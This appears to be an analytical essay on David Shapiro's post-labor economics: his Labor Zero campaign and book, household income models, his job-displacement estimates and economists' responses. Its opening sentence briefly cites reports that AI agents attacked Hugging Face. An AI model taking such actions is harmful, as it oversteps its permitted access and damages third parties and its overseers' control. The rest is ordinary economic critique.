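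Companies can also select for safer AI after a failure. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face*, argued that all companies should rethink how they secure their agents, and those that do will presumably prefer safer ones. Shapiro has roughly this kind of feedback in mind. It's a reasonable way to improve products whose failures people can survive and learn from, but the worry about superintelligence was always that people might not survive the first serious failure.

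Shapiro did not turn against acceleration over the summer. On September 23, 2026, he published a video called "Acceleration is 100% inevitable". Two years earlier, he had argued that acceleration was the right choice, which is harder to defend than the claim that nobody can stop it.

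## Post-labor economics and the Labor Zero campaign

Shapiro developed post-labor economics to answer viewers who kept asking him what AI would do to their jobs. He worked on the idea on and off for a few years before making it his main project in 2025.

Students' questions at a Clemson University talk led Shapiro to make "Post AGI Economics", a November 2023 video that presented an early public version of his post-labor economics. In *Understanding Post-Labor Economics in Six Easy Steps*, from July 2025, he calls it his most popular video but advises readers not to watch it because it is "horribly out of date".

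In January 2024, Shapiro wrote that the real catastrophe to fear from AI was the loss of "economic agency", people's power to get income and influence economic life. According to Personal Learnings, his November 2024 manifesto had 11 principles for replacing neoliberalism, the market-first approach of recent decades, with decentralized power and local ownership. These plans relied heavily on blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls.

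The six-part series followed in July 2025. It covers, in order, the history of automation, the decline of labor, political power, measurement, policy, and life after work. The host of The Jim Rutt Show said it was 250 pages long, and Shapiro described it as practice for a book.

On December 30, 2025, he announced Labor Zero, a movement to abolish the need for human labor. He calls the opposing belief, that people must keep working out of necessity or virtue, "laborism". A Kickstarter campaign for the book was open by mid-February 2026 and had 48 hours left on April 14, according to Shapiro's *Post-Labor Economics* page. By then it had over 1,000 backers and about five times its goal, and it reportedly raised more than $46,000. That's a good result for an economics book, although the backers amounted to well under 1% of the subscribers he had reported a year earlier.

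In *My movement is taking shape*, from June 2026, Shapiro published a charter with twelve objectives and twelve values and wrote that the manuscript of *Labor Zero*, a book that shares the campaign's name, was finished. The book was still on pre-order when Shapiro promoted it on September 27.

*Labor Zero* is probably the book he had earlier called *The Great Decoupling*. Video Highlight's *A Post-Labor Economics Manifesto* gives that as the working title of his book on post-labor economics, and he was still using it in August 2025. In June 2026 he said he had been writing *Labor Zero* for two years, so he would have been working on it while using the earlier title. But he also said the project had grown into several books, and the old title could belong to one of the others.

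### Better, faster, cheaper, safer

In *Post-Labor Economics Explained in 8 Minutes*, Shapiro argues that once a machine does a task better, faster, cheaper and more safely than a person, paying the person stops making economic sense. He sorts everything people offer employers into strength, dexterity, cognition and empathy, and says machines are moving into all four. He considers creativity a mixture of cognition and empathy, so he doesn't list it separately.

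Competition then pushes firms to replace workers. Labor is often a firm's largest cost, so a firm that automates can undercut one that doesn't. Laid-off workers look for jobs in other fields, which lowers pay there too. If enough programmers retrain to install air conditioning, for example, installers will earn less.

Shapiro calls the next problem the economic agency paradox. Most household spending comes from wages, so when firms each cut staff to save money, fewer people can afford their products.

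He considers the loss of bargaining power an even bigger problem. Workers can refuse to work, and he argues that governments and owners made concessions because they needed workers and soldiers. If machines can produce goods and fight wars, rulers lose a strong reason to listen to them. He warns that states that don't need their people produce "gulags and pogroms and purges". The gulag is a bad example, since it consisted of forced labor camps and the Soviet state wanted the work.

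The arguments about customers and power are in tension. Owners who need customers have a reason to keep everyone else solvent, but a shortage of customers matters much less to owners whose machines can supply whatever they want. Total spending could also hold up if owners bought yachts and data centers while everyone else got poorer. Shapiro writes that "everyone loses" when wages disappear, but his argument about power matters more because some owners might do very well.

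A lot also depends on the word "cheaper". A lawyer may type faster than her secretary and still employ him, because she can't bill clients for an hour she spends typing. Similarly, people could keep jobs that machines do better if machines are scarce and have more valuable uses. Shapiro himself gives reasons they might be scarce when he criticizes Silicon Valley's talk of everything becoming free, since robots still need batteries, chips and energy. But even if people still had work, it might not pay enough to live on. On Rutt's show, Shapiro said a humanoid robot's labor could cost one to three dollars an hour, and a person competing with it couldn't charge much more.

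The usual objection is that technology has always created new jobs. Shapiro replies that it creates new goods and services, and that people did the work of providing them only because nothing else could. No law of economics requires a human to do the work. He overstates this when he writes that "Technology has never created a new job", since he had told Rutt that it sometimes does, citing data centers. But his main point is sound, because the historical record is about machines that could replace some human abilities, and it is weaker evidence about machines that could replace all of them.

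He does expect some paid jobs to survive, because customers will still want human musicians, athletes and perhaps baristas, and the law will still require someone who can be held responsible, such as a judge. In April 2025 he estimated that about 20% of jobs were protected in these ways. In January 2026 he published a model in which limited human attention caps the share of people in the labor force at 12 to 15%. The model assumes that machines beat people at every economically valuable task, so it isn't evidence that they will.

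### One household's income

Shapiro's remedy begins with the three sources of household income: wages, returns on capital (such as dividends and rent), and government transfers (such as pensions and benefits). If wages shrink, the other two have to grow. He accepts a basic income as a floor, but he doesn't want people to depend on it because the next legislature could cancel it. He wants them to own a share of the economy through public wealth funds, employee ownership, cooperatives and "baby bonds", which give every newborn some capital to invest.

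A hypothetical household lives on $80,000 a year and then loses most of its wages. The table shows two ways to replace them.

| Source | Today | Wider ownership | Transfers alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | $72,000 (90%) | $16,000 (20%) | $16,000 (20%) |
| Capital | $4,000 (5%) | $40,000 (50%) | $4,000 (5%) |
| Transfers | $4,000 (5%) | $24,000 (30%) | $60,000 (75%) |

The household has the same amount to spend in each case. The July 2025 version of Shapiro's Economic Agency Index compares the three sources and flags dependence on transfers. It would record a move from 90:5:5 to 20:50:30 under wider ownership and flag the 20:5:75 split in the last column.

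The index should be read alongside total income. If the household's wages fall to $16,000 and nothing replaces the lost pay, its total income drops to $24,000 and capital's share rises from 5% to almost 17%, although the household owns nothing new and is much poorer. The index is also narrower than Shapiro's first version, from November 2024. According to Personal Learnings, that version had five measures, including people's control over their time and their power to get grievances resolved. Those are closer to what he means by agency, but much harder to measure than income.

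The bigger difficulty is the amount of capital required. To earn an extra $36,000 a year at a 4% return, a household would need another $900,000 in assets, either in its own name or in a fund that pays it dividends. For the roughly 130 million households in the United States, that comes to about $117 trillion. Automation might raise returns and reduce the amount needed, but baby bonds and employee share plans would take a very long time to come close to that amount.

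The existing funds that Shapiro cites are also less of a precedent than he suggests. Alaska's usually pays each resident one or two thousand dollars a year. Norway's is enormous, but it supports the government's budget and doesn't pay citizens a dividend. These funds show that a state can own a lot of capital on behalf of its people, but not that the income can replace wages.

His charter would add public stakes in computing power, chip factories and leading AI models. In June 2026 he criticized Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal to take half the equity of the leading AI labs, arguing that it targeted the least profitable part of the industry and ignored chips and infrastructure. He preferred broader levies and an independent fund that would pay automatic dividends. Broader levies would reach more of the industry's money, but the fund would still have to grow before it could support anyone.

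The charter proposes a "post-labor strike", a public power to halt high-risk AI systems, to replace the lost bargaining power. Shapiro writes that training runs are "detectable, excludable, and measurable" and suggests hardware controls and international compliance regimes. This is an odd proposal from someone who rejected a pause in AI research as geopolitically unworkable. It depends largely on governments being able to detect and stop dangerous training runs, which would also make a pause more practical than he had said.

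### Counting the lost jobs

Shapiro says the decline of labor began long before AI. In the July 2025 overview, he notes that about 97% of American men of prime working age were in the labor force in 1953, but only 89.2% in May 2025. Manufacturing employment fell from 19.5 million in 1979 to 12.75 million. But the share of prime-age women in the labor force rose from about four in ten in the early 1950s to more than three in four in 2025, so the drop in manufacturing and men's employment does not amount to a general decline in paid work.

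On August 1, 2025, Shapiro estimated that the United States had lost 300,000 to 500,000 jobs to AI and automation that year. He inferred this from output growing faster than hours worked, labor's falling share of income, and a rise in discouraged workers, who want a job but have stopped looking. Layoff announcements that explicitly blamed AI or automation covered only about 21,000 to 28,000 jobs.

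In February 2026, he estimated that AI had displaced 200,000 to 300,000 jobs, or kept employers from creating them, in all of 2025. This time he used two methods. The first, modeled on how epidemiologists estimate excess deaths, counted layoffs above a baseline and subtracted those he attributed to federal cuts, tariffs and the tech industry's correction after overhiring. The second compared employment with productivity to estimate how many jobs were missing, while allowing for the collapse in immigration. Both gave about the same range.

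The new estimate is much lower. Its upper end for twelve months equals the lower end of his earlier figure for seven. He deserves credit for trying a second method and publishing a smaller number, but both methods have the same weakness. In each, he subtracts the causes he knows about and attributes the rest to AI, so the effects of any cause he misses or underestimates are counted as AI's. The total is also small relative to the labor market, since 300,000 is less than 0.2% of the about 160 million jobs in the United States.

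Fortune (2026) reported that employers had blamed AI for nearly 55,000 US job cuts in the first 11 months of 2025, or 4.5% of the total. Shapiro's estimate is about four to five times higher, partly because he includes jobs that were never created. Employers' explanations are not conclusive, because a company can blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway. Peter Cappelli of the Wharton School told Fortune that many companies announcing such cuts say only that they expect AI to cover the work, because they think investors want to hear that.

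His timeline has similar problems. In July 2025, Shapiro wrote that "we're barreling toward a post-labor economy by 2040-2060". The same passage says that up to 40% of jobs in advanced countries could be automated by 2050, and that automation could be eliminating 2 million American jobs a year by the 2040s. At that rate, eliminating 160 million jobs would take 80 years, even if no new ones appeared. His dates require much faster job losses than the figures he cites.

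His later statements are more alarming but no more precise. A January 2026 essay is titled "85% Of People Will be Unemployable", and a September 2026 video is titled "Most jobs are going away". He has also explained why job losses may lag behind the technology. In May 2026, responding to talk of the "last 300 days of work", he wrote that executives are cautious, legal departments raise objections, and companies need time to build new tools into their products.

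### What economists expect

In the July 2025 overview, Shapiro cites the MIT economist David Autor to support his claim that automation has destroyed jobs faster than it has created them. Autor's more recent work supports Shapiro less. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) argue that AI will change the value of human expertise rather than simply eliminate jobs.

Automation can change a job's pay and entry requirements without eliminating the job, and the effect depends on which parts the machine takes over. Satellite navigation made a taxi driver's knowledge of the streets less valuable, so more people could do the job and experienced drivers lost an advantage. If software takes over an accountant's routine entries, the remaining work needs more skill, so there may be fewer accountants, but each can charge more.

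Shapiro's four tests work best for single tasks, and most jobs combine many tasks. Google's James Manyika told the technology newsletter Platformer that it's much easier to automate a task than a job. Shapiro can answer that a machine that does every task also does the whole job. Autor and Thompson include this possibility in their scenarios, which range from gradual automation to the complete obsolescence of human labor. They differ from Shapiro mainly in being less certain. He treats complete obsolescence as the eventual outcome, while they stress how hard it is to know which occupations will struggle.

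So far, the employment data fit a narrower problem than the one he describes. *What is really happening to jobs?*, from Stanford's economic policy institute, SIEPR, concludes that AI probably has little effect on overall employment but may be part of the reason new graduates are struggling. Some of the best evidence comes from Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. Their 2025 study, Brookings explains, combined measures of each occupation's exposure to AI with employment records from ADP, a payroll processor. It found a 13% relative decline in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs. Their August 2026 paper, "No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...", put employment in that group 19% below that of its peers.

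This supports one of Shapiro's better observations. He wrote in July 2025 that entry-level jobs become scarce early in an industrial revolution, and in May 2026 he warned that companies were paying for senior judgment without training the juniors who would later have it. A firm can save money this way for years before it runs short of experienced people. But a relative decline doesn't mean that AI has eliminated the same share of young people's jobs, since some young people may have found work in less exposed occupations.

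In April 2026 Shapiro gave a general answer to discouraging research about AI, arguing that academic publishing is so slow that studies describe outdated models. That's a reasonable objection to a test of what an old model could do, but it's less persuasive against payroll records, which show whom employers were paying after they had access to newer models. Those records can't rule out a much larger effect later, especially if companies adopt AI as slowly as he says they do.

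A paper from the Carnegie Endowment, a policy think tank, recommends preparing for several outcomes by collecting better data and testing wage insurance and training programs. Wage insurance pays part of the difference when someone loses a job and has to take a lower-paying one. It would help in the future Autor and Thompson consider more likely, but not someone who can't find another job. Shapiro's wealth funds would help that person, provided governments started building them decades before anyone needed the money.
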